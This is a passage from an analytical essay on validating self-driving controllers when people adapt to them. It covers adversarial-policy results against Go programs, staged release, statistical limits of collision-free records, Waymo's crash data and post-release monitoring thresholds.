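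Adaptation also makes the search's probabilities out of date, because they come from a model of past behaviour. If one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out without looking, the search ranks that path low. Once people learn that the car always stops, the figure might rise to one in 100. Engineers should repeat the search using probabilities taken from their simulated agents after those agents have learned.

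### Opponents trained to win

An opponent that studies the controller won't limit itself to likely behaviour, so the next test is to train such an opponent. The best evidence on this comes from games. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents of this kind against simulated humanoid players that had learned by self-play. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that those players were below human ability, so lack of skill might have explained their weakness against the trained opponents.

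In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of it, yet lost to human amateurs. KataGo played very well on average but had a weakness that ordinary opponents never found.

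Tseng and colleagues then tested three repairs:

| Repair | Losses to the original adversary | Losses to an adversary trained against the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Few | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

Training the new adversary in the first row took 8% as much compute as the repair, and training the one in the second row took less than 5%. The repairs made attacks harder. When the program in the second row examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, that adversary won only 4% of games. But another adversary, from the last of the nine rounds, still won 42% when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

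Three intermediate versions of the program had seemed more robust because the adversaries trained against them did poorly. The last adversary beat those versions too, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety unless the tester has tried several adversaries from different starting points.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later combined two types of network and cut the original attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 existing games, and Tseng and colleagues had already found that a fixed attack is easy to defend against. Training a new adversary against the combined network is a harder test. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, which would fit what Distelzweig and colleagues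 found in driving.

A car firm should freeze the version of the controller it intends to release and train at least two kinds of adversary against it in simulation, one rewarded for causing collisions and one for making the car give way. Both must obey the physical limits of a real person or vehicle. After each repair, the firm needs to test the controller against the old adversaries and train new ones. Even then, it can report only how much effort it put into searching without finding an attack that worked, not a failure rate.

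### Staged release

Real people may respond in ways that no simulated agent did, so the firm should release the controller in stages. Waymo described such a sequence in July 2026. A new vehicle model was driving itself with a specialist present. In four new cities, the company was about to remove the specialist and carry only employees before admitting the public.

These stages limit the harm from an early mistake, but a small fleet spread across a city gives people little chance to learn. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 encounters with pedestrians each week. In a neighbourhood of 2,000 people, the average resident would reach 36 encounters, the number in the driving experiment described earlier, after 24 weeks. In a city of 200,000, the same number would take 46 years. A firm that wants to see adaptation should concentrate its cars in one neighbourhood and keep the controller fixed. It also needs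 a period without a specialist on board, because people may behave differently when they see someone who could intervene.

### What an absence of collisions can support

If each encounter has a collision probability p and encounters are independent, the chance of no collisions in n encounters is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If each encounter independently has a probability p of ending in a collision, the chance of seeing no collisions in n encounters is about e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 3. So if a firm observes no collisions in n encounters, it can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 encounters without a collision. If one collision occurs, it needs about 47,000 encounters in total.

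The claim covers only how people behaved during the test. Suppose that 3,000 of the 30,000 encounters involved people who already knew the car well. For them, the data support only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which is ten times weaker than the overall claim. Repeated encounters with the same residents are also not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Estimating where behaviour will settle takes even more data when the feedback is strong.

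### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has the largest record of this kind. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate. IIHS's independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million miles and counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, a broader measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

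These figures include the effects of any adaptation so far. Even if pedestrians in San Francisco have become bolder around the cars, the cars have injured very few of them. The figures are good evidence about the cars' effect up to June 2026, but not about how people will behave after ten more years, or when such cars make up half the traffic.

Front-to-rear crashes fell the least, by 48%, and made up 88 of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes. Drivers who misjudge a cautious car ahead would cause this type of crash, but the totals don't show which vehicle was in front or whether anyone had changed their habits.

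A cumulative percentage is also slow to reveal a change. Waymo (2026) had reported the same 82% reduction three months earlier, after 220 million miles. If the crash rate had doubled over the next 51 million miles, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. The rounded figures imply a rate of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 crashes per million miles for those three months, assuming a similar human benchmark in both periods, so no such doubling occurred. A firm should publish each period's results separately so that readers don't have to estimate them.

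The software also changes. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer cautions that today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. People may also have adapted to a version that is no longer on the road.

### What to log after release

Collisions are too rare to serve as the main warning. If a firm claims a collision rate of at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, it should expect up to three collisions over 30,000 encounters, and chance alone could easily produce five or six. It would take seven to reject the claim at the usual 5% level, and no firm should wait that long to act.

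Regulators may act before a failure causes an injury or collision. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo told Sataua that these incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The failures came from the cars themselves, not from other drivers adapting to them. Nobody could have predicted them from Waymo's injury statistics, because the human benchmark in those statistics excludes freeways. Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and corrections, but the cars kept entering construction zones after freeway rides resumed.

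Three other measures can reveal adaptation early. The thresholds here are illustrative, for a firm with a 90% coverage target and a collision limit of 1 in 10,000:

| Measure | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast errors larger than the margin | More than 12.8% of 1,000 encounters in one district | Widen the margin there |
| Conflicts, where only the car's action prevents a collision | More than 2% of encounters | Withdraw the controller from the district |
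| Forced yielding, where the car gives way to someone without priority | Three monthly rises in a row | Stop updates and repeat the adversarial tests |

The firm should calculate coverage separately by place and by how often people there have met the car. Overall coverage of 90% could combine 92% in new districts with 80% in the oldest one, if the oldest supplies a sixth of the encounters. The firm can estimate how often people have met the car without tracking individuals by dividing the fleet's encounters in each district by the number of residents. Results can also depend on which crashes are counted. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as the exception to the result for police-reportable crashes, yet Waymo's figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

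The coverage threshold of 12.8% is three standard errors above the permitted 10%. With 50 districts and weekly checks, it would produce three or four false alarms a year. A threshold at the 5% significance level would produce two or three a week, and engineers would soon ignore them. When the firm widens the margin, it has to include the allowance for people's response to the wider margin.

Engineers can derive the conflict threshold from the collision limit. If tests support a failure rate of at most 0.5% of conflicts, a conflict rate of 2% gives at most 0.02 × 0.005, or 1 collision in 10,000 encounters. By the 3/n rule, supporting the 0.5% figure takes 600 conflicts without a collision, which a firm can stage on a closed track with dummies. To count conflicts on the street, engineers can replay each recorded encounter with the car holding its speed and check whether it would have hit someone.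 If conflicts rise, widening the margin may be the wrong response, because the extra room may be encouraging people to step out.

Forced yielding can rise while coverage stays excellent, so it may be the first sign that people are learning to exploit the car.

After the firm withdraws a controller, people who have learned that the car always stops will keep stepping out for a while, and the previous version may not be safe around them. Until the firm has tested the old controller against current behaviour, it should reduce speeds or take the cars out of the district.
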